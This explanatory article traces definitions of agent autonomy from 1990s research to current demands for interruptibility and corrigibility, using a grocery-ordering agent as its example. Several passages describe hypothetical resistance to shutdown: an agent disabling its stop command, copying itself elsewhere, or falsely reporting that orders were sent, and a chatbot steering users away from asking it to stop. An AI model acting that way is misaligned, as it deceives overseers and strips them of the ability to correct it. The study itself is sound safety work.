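# Agents That Act Without Human Intervention, and Whether They Can Still Be Stopped

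## The 1990s definition of an agent and the wish to be able to stop one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Examples include a mobile robot and a program that sorts incoming email. Researchers who tried to define the word in the mid-1990s put autonomy first among an agent's properties, meaning roughly that the system runs without a person stepping in. Thirty years later, researchers and regulators who work on AI safety ask that a person always be able to step in to pause, correct or shut down an agent.

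### Telling an agent from a program

The survey *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) notes that mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) explains that researchers had studied learning, reasoning, vision and planning separately, and expected that combining them would be easy. A typical product of that period was MYCIN, an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's judgement) that advised doctors on infections. Unlike an agent, MYCIN relied on people to enter the facts and act on its advice, because it had no sensors and did not carry out treatment.

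Pattie Maes, who ran a research group on autonomous agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also had a more practical motive for building agents. She thought computers overwhelmed ordinary people. In 1994 she complained that users had to start every task and monitor every event themselves, according to *Agents*, a set of lecture notes from Brandeis University. MIT News reported in 1995 that one mouse click produced roughly one task, which took too much of users' time and attention as computers took on more tasks. *Intelligent Software*, Maes's 1995 article for Scientific American, proposed delegation as the remedy. "Instead of exercising complete control", people would share the work with software that could also start tasks. Her group built agents that watched a user and automated any regular habits they detected. If somebody always forwarded messages containing the word "meeting"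 to an assistant, an email agent might offer to do the forwarding.

The consultancy Ovum predicted that the agent industry would be worth 3.5 billion dollars by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term, applied to anything, and by 1998 Jennings and colleagues were reporting fears of a backlash like the one AI had suffered in the 1980s. For the word to be useful, researchers had to explain how an agent differed from existing software.

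In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reported that friends and colleagues often asked them that question. They collected ten definitions of an agent, along with a mailing list's guide that deliberately gave none, and tested several of the definitions on a payroll program. Some counted it as an agent. A leading textbook of the time defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. If input counts as perceiving and output as acting, that definition makes every program an agent.

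Franklin and Graesser's definition was stricter. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document does not qualify either, though one that corrects errors as the writer types might. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a consequence of having a definition.

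### The weak notion of agency

Wooldridge and Jennings took a more modest line. They set out a "weak" notion of agency that they thought fairly uncontroversial, and kept it apart from a stronger one, popular within AI, on which researchers also describe or build the system in mental terms such as belief, intention and obligation. The weak notion covers hardware or, more usually, software with four properties:

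- Autonomy: it works without a person directing it at each step and has some say over its own behaviour.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of shared language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment, which may be a physical place, the Internet or a user at a screen, and responds in time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, besides responding to events.

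Wooldridge and Jennings define autonomy to mean that agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have "some kind of ...".

An agent must meet two conditions to be autonomous in the 1995 sense. First, it must keep working without a person or another machine having to step in. Second, its own processing must at least partly determine what it does next and the information it holds while working. A clockwork toy runs across the floor without help but fails the second condition because it has no control over where it goes. A program that draws up its own plan and chooses its own methods still fails the first condition if it waits for a person to approve each step.

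The wording is also looser than it first appears, since it rules out only "direct" intervention and requires only "some kind of" control. An earlier survey by Wooldridge and Jennings, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, described autonomy as operating without direct human intervention "or guidance". It found that even autonomy and rationality together made a poor test of agenthood, since one could describe a transistor, the simplest kind of electronic switch, as an autonomous rational agent. The better-known definition drops "or guidance" and adds control over actions and internal state, so an agent that takes instructions can meet it.

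Jennings and colleagues kept the clause almost unchanged in 1998, while admitting that autonomy is hard to define. They pointed out that autonomous systems were not new, and gave as examples thermostats, the control systems of nuclear reactors, and xbiff, a small Unix program that displays an icon when mail arrives. They did not call these systems agents because none of them acts flexibly, which for them included being reactive, pro-active and social. A thermostat is therefore an agent for Franklin and Graesser but not for Jennings and colleagues, although both agree that it works unattended. The thermostat also shows that autonomy in this sense is not dangerous in itself.

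The weak notion leaves open whether an agent obeys. Wooldridge and Jennings did discuss "benevolence", the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that each will always try to do what is asked of it, but they listed it among "other attributes" that researchers sometimes discuss. They did not mention stopping an agent. Franklin and Graesser did so briefly, observing that a software agent typically runs until it decides not to, and that "some human can pull the plug, but not always". They were referring to mobile agents, programs that move between machines across the Internet and may travel beyond their user's power to call them back. Such an agent can be unstoppable without resisting, because its user can no longer reach it.

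### The demand for a stop button

Franklin and Graesser mentioned the ability to stop an agent only as an aside, but it has since become a formal requirement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, human operators must be able to safely pause, redirect or stop an agent whenever they choose and to reverse what it has done, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. (Researchers define interruptibility and related terms in several ways, some much narrower than this.) Bengio and colleagues argue that agents give people fewer chances to intervene than other AI systems do, that errors compound from one step to the next, that some actions cannot be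 undone, and that a capable enough agent might resist shutdown to preserve its goals. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, and a Chinese standards committee calls for "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations.

The definition and the demand seem to conflict. Wooldridge and Jennings treat working without intervention as part of what makes something an agent, while Bengio and colleagues say a person must be able to intervene at any moment. Taken literally, this suggests that a system with a working stop button is not quite an agent, and that every gain in safety reduces its autonomy.

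The Singapore report has the same tension. Its contributors describe general-purpose AI agents as systems that "autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals" and then ask for a way to halt them. A hundred specialists probably did not overlook a flat contradiction, which is a weak reason to suspect that "autonomy" has more than one meaning. The 1995 clause also leaves some room for stopping an agent, because it describes how the agent operates, and a machine that runs unattended all night can still have an off switch.

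The condition that an agent have "some kind of control" over its internal state is harder to reconcile with the safety demand. An overseer, meaning a person entitled to correct or stop the agent, may want to replace its goal halfway through a job. If the goal is part of the agent's internal state, the overseer is changing something the agent is supposed to control. The clause does not specify how much control an agent must have, so it leaves open whether the agent would still be autonomous.

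### A shop, its owner and an LLM agent

Suppose the owner of a small grocery shop uses an agent to reorder stock overnight. The agent checks the day's sales against what is left on the shelves, compares suppliers' prices and places orders in time for the morning delivery. It has all four properties of the weak notion of agency. It works without direction while the owner sleeps, exchanges messages with suppliers' systems, responds to a sudden run on bottled water, and plans for the weekend without being prompted. Maes expected something like this in 1995, when she wrote of agents with authority to carry out transactions or represent people in their absence.

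Suppose the owner checks her phone at two in the morning. She may want to hold one order because 400 pots of yoghurt will never sell, change the agent's goal because she has decided to close for a fortnight and needs the shelves empty, or switch the agent off. Each of these is an intervention, meaning that a person changes what a running system does. The agent can still work alone on every night when she sleeps through.

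If she set the system up today, it would probably be an LLM agent. An LLM, or large language model, is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. It cannot place an order by itself, so it needs a second program, which engineers call a harness, to carry out its requests. ZenML, a company that makes tools for machine-learning engineers, describes the arrangement as a loop. The harness sends the model the record of the task so far and a list of available tools, such as looking up a price or placing an order. If the model's reply includes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished.

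*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four layers of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The company's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes agents as "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks with minimum human input". This is very close to the 1995 clause, with "minimum" in place of "without".

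The split between model and harness matters to the shop owner because the model only requests the yoghurt, and a harness with the right controls can refuse to pass the order on. Switching the agent off can be as simple as ending the loop. According to ZenML, however, the means of stopping and resuming work are among the things a production harness adds to the basic loop, and a hobbyist's version may have none. Ending the loop also does not cancel an order that has already reached the supplier, which is why Bengio and colleagues ask for ways to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop them.

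How should the agent decide what to buy? In their earlier survey, Wooldridge and Jennings mention a common view of rationality, on which a rational agent does as well as it can by some "valuation function", a rule that gives each result a number. When results are uncertain, the usual method is to compare expected values. To find the expected value of a choice, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of a hot Saturday, and a large order of ice cream would make a profit of 200 pounds in hot weather and a loss of 100 in cool weather. The expected value of the order is

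0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × (−100) = 140 − 30 = 110 pounds.

Ordering nothing is worth zero, so an agent that maximises expected value places the order. An LLM agent may never do this calculation, but theorists often assume an agent that does when they ask whether it has a reason to resist being stopped. The result can also be wrong if the agent lacks information. If the owner knows that the freezer is failing but the agent has no record of it, the agent still values the order at 110 pounds.

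The agent might instead learn what to order by reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that tend to bring more reward over time become more likely. If the reward is each day's profit, a learner in the shop might begin by ordering almost at random and, after many months, stock up on ice cream before hot weekends without anyone having written that rule. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models before release, but the model inside an LLM agent usually stays fixed while it works. If the shop's system keeps learning, then whenever the owner wakes at night and cancels an order, the cancellation becomes part of the system's experience and can change what it orders later.

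## Four meanings of autonomy, and which of them exclude interruption

Researchers use "autonomy" for at least four properties of an agent. Operational autonomy means carrying out a task without a person taking part in each step. Control over one's own actions means that the agent, not whoever sends it a request, decides whether to act. An agent with goal autonomy has its own goals and takes on other people's requests only when they serve those goals. In the textbook sense, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own experience instead of its designer's prior knowledge. An agent can have one of these properties without the others, and they have different consequences for a person who wants to stop it.

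### Four readings of "without intervention"

The 1995 phrase about operating "without the direct intervention of humans" is itself ambiguous. The shop agent could fit it in several ways:

- It needs no intervention if it can finish the night's orders when nobody steps in.
- It receives no intervention if nobody in fact steps in that night.
- It cannot receive intervention if no command from the owner would reach it, perhaps because her phone has no connection to the machine it runs on.
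- It refuses intervention if her command arrives and the agent goes on ordering anyway.

On the night she cancels the yoghurt, the agent receives an intervention it did not need in order to finish. On a night when she sleeps through a misplaced decimal point in a supplier's price list, it needs an intervention and receives none. An overseer has a problem only if the agent is out of reach or refuses to be interrupted. The other two meanings, that the agent receives no intervention or needs none, could describe any uneventful night.

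In the 1995 wording, agents "operate without" intervention, which suggests that they receive none. Jennings and colleagues changed this slightly in 1998, when they wrote that a system "should be able to act" without intervention, which describes an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, also treats autonomy as an ability, defining it as a "capacity to operate without external guidance". *Agent Software*, by Jennings, sets a lower bar, requiring only that agents do "the majority of their problem solving tasks" without direct intervention and have "a degree of control" over their actions and state.

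### Operational autonomy

Operational autonomy is an agent's ability to finish its work without intervention, at least for the task in hand. An agent keeps that ability when somebody fits an off switch, just as a person who can walk home alone keeps that ability when a friend offers a lift. If operational autonomy instead meant receiving no intervention, it would depend more on the owner than on the machine. The shop agent would lose its autonomy when its owner opened the app at two in the morning and regain it when she fell asleep. OpenAI's definition of agents, which Lassiter and Bent quote, also describes an ability to work unaided: "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

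Some agents must be able to work without human help because help would come too late. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, mention NASA's Remote Agent Architecture, software for directing unmanned spacecraft on distant planetary missions. Signals take so long to travel to Earth and back that ground controllers could not deal with an urgent fault, so NASA designed the software to run with no human in the loop. Such a spacecraft is hard to interrupt because it is far away, and a probe that only followed orders from Earth would take just as long to stop.

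Bradshaw and colleagues also separate two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in the "autonomous region" of a country. Neither implies the other. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because a mistake would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers micromanaged them, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle. The shop owner might make this error by letting an agent that is good at ordering bread and milk order the Christmas turkeys with no spending limit.

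Self-sufficiency concerns what the machine can do, whereas self-directedness depends largely on what people permit. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine and answer for the consequences. Whoever delegates the authority can normally take it back. An agent with operational autonomy must be self-sufficient enough for its task and be left alone long enough to do it, but neither condition requires permanent permission.

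Self-sufficiency also holds only for a particular situation. In Bradshaw and colleagues' example, a household thermostat works well by itself until somebody uses it as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. "Needs no intervention" therefore always means "needs none in the conditions its designers had in mind", and an agent that works unattended may meet other conditions, which makes a means of stopping it more useful. Bradshaw and colleagues call a machine frustrating or even dangerous if it cannot respond to human direction when something goes wrong. They also criticize "strong silent automation", David Woods's term for machines that do not communicate what people need in order to predict and control them. An owner with a working stop button may not press it if she does not know what the agent is doing.

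### Control over one's own actions

The other half of the 1995 clause concerns control, which Jennings and colleagues explain by comparing agents with objects. In object-oriented programming, an object is a part of a program that bundles data with the procedures, called methods, that work on the data. It can keep its data private, so it controls its own state. It doesn't control its behaviour, because other objects can run any method the programmer has made available to them at any time. If the shop's stock list is an object with a method for removing an item, calling that method from another part of the program always removes the item.

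When agent *j* asks agent *i* to do something, *i* decides whether to do it. Jennings and colleagues sum this up in a slogan: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001) focuses on timing and says that an agent "can decide when to say 'Go'", while an object's methods run under the control of whatever calls them.

The power to refuse requests has a practical purpose, which is to protect the agent's owner. The same people usually design all the objects in a system and can assume that the objects share a goal, but agents may come from different organisations that want different things. When a supplier's agent asks a shop's agent to buy 400 pots of yoghurt, the shop's owner wants her agent to be able to decline. If it carried out every request, anybody who could send it a message could control it.

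If an agent treats every message as a request, it may weigh its owner's "stop" against other considerations, just as it would a supplier's sales pitch. This can happen in an LLM agent. When the owner types "stop ordering", her words are added to the record from which the model produces its next reply. The model may respond by stopping, but the basic loop doesn't guarantee that it will. If she ends the loop instead, the model has no part in the decision.

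An agent with control over its own actions can therefore refuse an instruction to stop that arrives as a message. Whether it can also prevent people from ending the process depends on how much it controls. The philosopher Michael Wheeler describes self-governance as control over oneself "or some relevant aspect of one's activity", and gives the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, as an example of control. The governor cannot prevent somebody from letting the boiler go cold. Wooldridge and Jennings require only "some kind of control", so an agent that chooses its suppliers and quantities but does not control whether it runs would meet their requirement.

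*Method Calls Not Considered Harmful* acknowledges that method calls would let one agent control another directly, but argues that programmers can allow them without breaking an agent's autonomy. Jennings and colleagues note that a programmer can also write an object's method so that it decides whether to act. In *Agent Software*, Jennings describes a problem with giving agents the freedom to decline. When agents make their own decisions, nobody can guarantee that they will manage their dependence on one another, and they may end up in deadlock, each waiting indefinitely for another.

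### Goal autonomy

Wooldridge and Jennings credit their clause on autonomy to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose own concept is more demanding. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he treats autonomy as relational, so an agent is autonomous from something. It may be autonomous from its environment, if stimuli do not simply dictate what it does, or from other agents. He divides autonomy from other agents into executive autonomy, roughly choosing how to pursue a goal, and motivational autonomy, roughly choosing which goals to pursue.

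An agent that is autonomous in this way has what Castelfranchi calls a "double filter" against influence. It filters beliefs by accepting only those it finds relevant and credible, and promises or threats cannot change them. For example, one can pay a person to say that a freezer works, but not to believe it. It filters goals through "self-interested goal adoption", taking on someone else's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has.

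*Bounded autonomy* (2007), an Institutional Robotics blog post on a book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, explains that one agent adopts another's goal when it wants the other to achieve it, for as long as it believes the other wants to achieve it. Suppose the owner wants empty shelves before a two-week holiday and her agent adopts the goal. If she cancels the holiday and the agent learns of it, it drops the goal without argument. An agent that adopts goals this way is easy to correct.

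Under the condition of self-interest, an agent adopts its owner's goals, including the goal of switching it off, only if doing so serves a goal of its own. An agent whose goal is to complete as many orders as it can may ignore a request to switch off simply because being off does not help it do that. Whether it would also act to keep itself running depends on its goals and on how it values the results of being stopped.

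An agent with goal autonomy can still be obedient. Franklin and Graesser imagined an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells it. It consults George and then acts, and they argue that it is still pursuing its own agenda, although they place it on the "fuzzy boundary" of their definition and think it quite useless. If George tells it to stop, it stops, because obeying him is its only drive. But if George is on holiday and his colleague asks it to stop, it has no reason of its own to comply. Someone designing an agent to serve an owner might find it more useful than they did.

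Castelfranchi valued the possibility of refusal. In a later lecture he described agents as critically adopting people's goals, "not just 'executing' them", and as able to violate norms in some situations. If an owner asks for baby food that the manufacturer has recalled, an agent that declines serves her better than one that places the order. But the same discretion would let the agent refuse her instruction to stop.

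Michael Luck and others, whose work Bradshaw and colleagues cite, go further and call an agent autonomous only if it generates its own goals. On that view the shop agent has no autonomy, however many nights it works alone, because its goal came from the owner.

An agent with goal autonomy may still be easy to stop by force, because having goals does not give it the means to pursue them. Castelfranchi argued that dependence and power should limit an agent's autonomy, and Institutional Robotics traces the limits to an agent's dependence on others and on the real world. The shop agent, for example, buys with the owner's money, so if she freezes the account, it keeps its goals but can't buy anything.

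### Independence from the designer's knowledge

Jennings and colleagues mention a "stronger sense" of autonomy, the ability to learn from experience, and refer to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Arundel Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on the book, explains that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, add that agents need some built-in knowledge to survive. The roboticist Luc Steels used a similar standard. Luck and d'Inverno report in *Autonomy* that he considered most robots automatic but not autonomous, because they could not escape their designers' control by forming their own behaviour while they worked.

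Autonomy in the sense of independence from the designer's knowledge neither prevents a person from stopping an agent nor makes it easier to stop. Suppose one shop orders bread with a program that has a fixed rule, 30 loaves on weekdays and 50 on Saturdays, and another uses a system that learned its quantities from eighteen months of sales. The second system is more autonomous in this sense, and both can be switched off in the same way. A firework does exactly what its maker designed it to do, but nobody can call it back once it has left the ground.

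Learning can still affect how reliable a stop is. If it can change everything the designer wrote, it can change a rule telling the agent to halt on command. The remedy is to put the means of stopping somewhere that learning does not alter, such as the harness of an LLM agent in which only the model learns.

The UMBC notes claim that an autonomous agent "can always say 'no'". This does not follow from the definition just before it, which makes a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. A system might learn from experience always to do as people tell it, and a programmer can write a rule that makes a system refuse requests without any learning. The claim belongs with Jennings and colleagues' contrast between agents and objects. Confusing the two ideas can make it seem that any system that learns will also resist requests.

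### Commands an agent may ignore

Engineers who wanted agents from different makers to work together had to agree on who could stop which agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published standards for this purpose. The October 2001 version of its *Agent Management Specification*, then at the experimental stage, required every platform that hosts agents to have exactly one "agent management system", a supervisory program that controls access to the platform and oversees the creation, deletion and migration of agents (FIPA, 2001). It also defined a life cycle for agents, with commands that move an agent from one state to another.

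| Command | Effect | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Ends the agent gracefully | The management system can request it; the agent may ignore the request |
| Destroy | Ends the agent by force | The management system only; the agent cannot ignore it |
| Suspend | Suspends the agent | The agent or the management system |
| Resume | Ends the suspension | The management system only |
| Wait | Puts the agent in a waiting state | The agent only |
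| Wake up | Ends the waiting | The management system only |
| Move | Puts a mobile agent in transit | The agent only |
| Execute | Ends the transit | The management system only |

Quit and destroy are the only commands for which FIPA says explicitly whether an agent can ignore them. Every agent must support quit, and if an agent ignores a request to quit, the management system has the authority to force it. An agent can suspend itself but cannot resume by itself. In the same document, FIPA still lets an agent turn down a request for a service it advertises in the platform's directory. The power to decline work is compatible with being subject to forced termination because the two concern different decisions.

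The arrangement has limits. Only the agent can start a move, and since each agent belongs to one platform at a time, a successful move puts it under a different management system. Franklin and Graesser's mobile agents are the extreme case of this. FIPA requires every agent to have an owner, but only the agent and the management system can issue life-cycle commands. If the shop's agent ran on a hosting company's platform, the owner would have to get the company's system to destroy it, which could be difficult at night.

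SARL, a programming language for agents, takes the opposite approach. Its documentation says that "because of the autonomy property" an agent can stop only by its own action, and that if another agent asks it to stop, it "must be able to accept or reject this query". An agent that agrees may still be unable to stop, because an agent made up of other agents must first have no members left. This rule follows from autonomy only if autonomy means control over one's own actions and continuing to run counts as one of those actions. It does not follow from operational autonomy. The rule also concerns what agents can do to one another, so a person with access to the computer can still end the whole program, including every agent in it, without their agreement.

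### A payroll program, a shop agent and an employee

Besides the ordinary payroll program, Franklin and Graesser asked about one that called itself on a certain day each month. That version would have operational autonomy, since no clerk would need to start it, but none of the other kinds. It cannot choose whether to pay, has no goals of its own and learns nothing. It also has no means of resisting a stop command, and somebody who knows about an error in advance can cancel the next run. But a program that is fast and unattended can still be almost impossible to interrupt in practice. If this one runs at three in the morning and sends the wages to the bank within seconds, nobody is likely to step in between the error and the payment.

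The shop agent has operational autonomy and some control over its actions, since it can turn suppliers down. It may have learned its order quantities from past sales. Its goal is the owner's, and it lacks goal autonomy as long as that is true. The owner can stop it in several ways, such as typing an instruction, ending the loop or freezing the account. Only the typed instruction relies on the agent's cooperation. It may also be what she tries first, because she normally deals with the agent by typing.

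Suppose instead that she employs a buyer to do the ordering. He has every kind of autonomy described here. He works without supervision, can refuse an instruction, has ambitions that have nothing to do with groceries, and learned most of what he knows before she met him. She can ask him to resign, but he can refuse, just as an agent can ignore "quit". She can still dismiss him by taking back his keys, cancelling his company card and telling suppliers not to accept his orders. Like "destroy", dismissal does not require his agreement, but it ends only his power to act for the shop, and he could still open a rival one.

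The buyer's position also shows why autonomy and outside control can grow together. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, argue that acting within an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. The buyer can order 400 pots of yoghurt on the shop's credit only because the owner gave him the card, so she can also take that power away. If she had put the account in his name alone, he could ignore his dismissal and keep ordering until the bank stepped in.

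## What it means for an agent to be interruptible or correctable

A system is interruptible if an overseer can pause, redirect or stop it at any point and the system does not prevent this. For a shop's owner to have that power over an agent, she needs a means of stopping it that works in time and that the agent does not defeat. She has no such means with a buyer who orders on his own account, because only the bank can stop him, and it may not act before the yoghurt arrives.

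### How a stop can fail

A hobbyist's version of the shop agent may have no stop control at all. If it runs on a hosting company's machine, the owner cannot unplug it either, so she has no direct way to stop it even though it is not resisting her.

Whether a stop works in time depends partly on how fast the agent acts. Time to stop is the time between the overseer's decision to intervene and the end of the harmful activity. If the owner needs ninety seconds to find her phone and open the app, and the agent places an order every three seconds, thirty more orders go out after she decides to stop it. A typed instruction may take even longer, because the model receives it only when the harness next calls the model. If the harness is halfway through sending a batch of orders, the model won't receive her "stop" until the whole batch has been sent. An agent that fails to notice an intervention is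 not resisting it, but the owner is charged the same either way.

The legal scholar Perez (2026) makes a similar point about railways in *The Law of Stop*. The law cannot make a train stop faster than its brakes allow, but a regulator can limit trains' speed and set a minimum gap between them so that the brakes are good enough. The owner could likewise cap the number of orders the harness passes on each minute. With a cap of two, three orders would go through in her ninety seconds instead of thirty.

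A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez observes, but a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. The shop agent might disable the stop command, start a copy of itself on another machine, or falsely tell the owner that the orders have already gone so that she sees no point in stopping it. All of these would be resistance to correction, meaning acts that prevent, delay or defeat an intervention.

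A stop mechanism has no effect until somebody uses it. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The escalator was interruptible throughout. An agent can likewise be interruptible while its owner is asleep, but unlike the riders, she does not know anything is wrong.

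### From switching an agent off to undoing its work

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes interruptibility as the ability to "turn an agent off", a crude but critical backstop. It suggests that whoever runs an agent for users could have to offer a graceful shutdown at any time. A user might halt one kind of action, for example by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials, or end its operation altogether.

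"Graceful" matters because an agent may be partway through a job. In Shavit and colleagues' example, an agent is arranging a five-person meeting and has sent two invitations when its user stops it. They proposed that agents prepare a fallback before they begin, such as a script to warn those two people that the meeting may not happen. They also wanted users to be able to stop any other agents the first one had started. Otherwise the owner could switch off the shop agent while its helpers went on negotiating with suppliers.

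The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a broader principle of interruptibility, which also includes pausing an agent, redirecting it and reversing what it has done. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to provide graduated responses, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally ending it. The owner who wants to hold the yoghurt order needs only a pause. With only an off switch, she would have to accept too much yoghurt or go without bread, so she might delay using it.

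Reversal differs from the other interventions because it depends on the world outside the agent. A harness can halt an agent instantly, but it cannot unsend an email or recall a lorry. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reverting its effects when necessary. That works for a deleted file with a backup. But if interruptibility required every action to be reversible, an agent that sends messages to strangers could never be fully interruptible. It is clearer to ask separately whether an overseer can stop an agent and how much of what it has done she can undo.

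Bengio and colleagues cite the OpenAI paper by Shavit and colleagues as asserting that agents must be architecturally incapable of tampering with a user's attempt to shut them down. Shavit and colleagues were more tentative. They wrote that such a rule "could be" an important principle, and left open whether an agent should ever be able to prevent its own termination, for example when it is malfunctioning but still helping in a life-threatening emergency.

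Developers can keep an agent from defeating a stop by limiting what it can do or by influencing what it tries to do. Bengio and colleagues recommend putting the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop, where nothing the model produces can affect it. Shavit and colleagues also suggested giving the agent the primary goal of shutting down gracefully when its user asks.

### Corrigibility

What an agent tries to do is the subject of Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist shutdown or a change to their preferences. At a minimum, a corrigible agent meets four conditions:

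- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least to tell the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agents it builds must also be corrigible.

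Corrigibility requires much more of an agent than interruptibility does. If the owner's stop command breaks after a software update, an interruptible agent need not mention it, but a corrigible one would at least tell her. She may also want to change the agent instead of stopping it, for example by replacing its goal of full shelves with one of empty shelves. The first condition covers that change as well as the off switch.

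An agent can be interruptible without being corrigible. If the shop agent would disable its off switch but has no access to it, the owner can still stop it. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on this arrangement, because a smarter-than-human agent might get around limits its builders thought were solid. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when the sensible step is to redesign the toaster. For the same reason, they reject simply penalising an agent for deception, since it would then have an incentive to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty does not cover.

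A corrigible agent can also fail to be interruptible. A spacecraft that does not resist commands still cannot respond to one before the signal reaches it. Corrigibility describes how an agent behaves when people try to correct it, so it does not speed up a slow stop mechanism or provide a missing one.

Soares and colleagues studied the idea formally by reducing it to a single button that tells an agent to shut down. They looked for a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximise) that met five conditions. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise carry on with its normal task. The third condition is there because an agent that valued shutdown too highly might do harm on purpose so that its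 programmers would switch it off. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five.

The 2015 formulation is still in use. Nayebi (2026), in a workshop paper on machine ethics, restates the five demands as the definition of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues had presented them as requirements for the shutdown problem, which they called corrigibility "in miniature". The difference affects what counts as corrigible, because the five demands include doing the normal task well, which is not among the four conditions, and omit repairing a broken button.

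### Shutdown instructability

The four conditions are hard to test because some concern intentions, and it is hard to observe whether an agent "attempts" to deceive. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) defined a related property, shutdown instructability, in terms of behaviour and its consequences.

The model has five steps. The agent makes an early decision, D₁, which may influence the person. The person then makes a request, H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. The agent makes a second decision, D₂, about how to respond. S is the outcome, where S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it created have shut down. U is the value of the result to the person. Keeping D₂ separate from S lets the model represent an agent that decides to shut down but cannot, perhaps because it has already created agents that ignore it.

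Write U₀ for the value the person would get if the system shut down, and *i* for the information the person has when making the request. P stands for probability and E for expected value, both calculated for the way the agent actually behaves. An agent is shutdown instructable if it satisfies three requirements:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks for shutdown, shutdown is certain. The "do" means that this holds when the request is simply imposed on the model, including in situations where the person would never have made it.
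- Vigilance: if E[U | *i*] < E[U₀ | *i*], then H = 0. Whenever the person's information implies that shutdown would be better than letting the agent proceed, the person asks for shutdown. The agent must ensure that this is so with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than a neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

The requirement of vigilance applies to the agent as well as the person, because the agent's early decision can make the person more or less vigilant. Carey and Everitt's running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time somebody spends talking to it. The chatbot could undermine vigilance by shaping the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or disobey by opening a new chat window when the user does ask.

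Carey and Everitt prove from the three requirements that a shutdown instructable agent is beneficial, meaning E[U] ≥ 0. When shutdown is the better choice given the person's information, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient agent complies, so the person gets the value of shutdown. In every other situation, the expected result is already at least as good as shutdown. Averaged over all situations, the agent is therefore worth at least as much as shutting it down, and caution ensures that shutting it down is worth at least zero.

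Some invented figures for the shop show what each requirement contributes. Suppose that on 80 per cent of nights the agent's orders bring a gain of 100 pounds, and that on the other 20 per cent an error in a price list leads to a loss of 500. If the owner never looks, the expected value of a night is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−500) = 80 − 100 = −20 pounds.

If she sees every error, stops the agent before the orders go out and loses nothing by doing so, the expected value is

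0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 pounds.

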